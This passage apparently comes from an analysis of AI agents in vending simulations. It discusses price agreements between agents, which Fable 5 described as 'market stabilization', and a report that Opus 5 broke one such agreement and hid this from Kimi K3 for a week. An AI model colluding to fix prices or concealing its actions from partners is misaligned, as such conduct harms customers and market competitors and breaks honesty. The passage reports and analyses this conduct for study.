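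The price agreements in the vending simulations fit this goal, and Fable 5 described one as "market stabilization". But they also raise profits directly, so they do not show that the agents valued predictability. The agreements did not reliably provide predictability either. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke one with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's competitors charged low prices.
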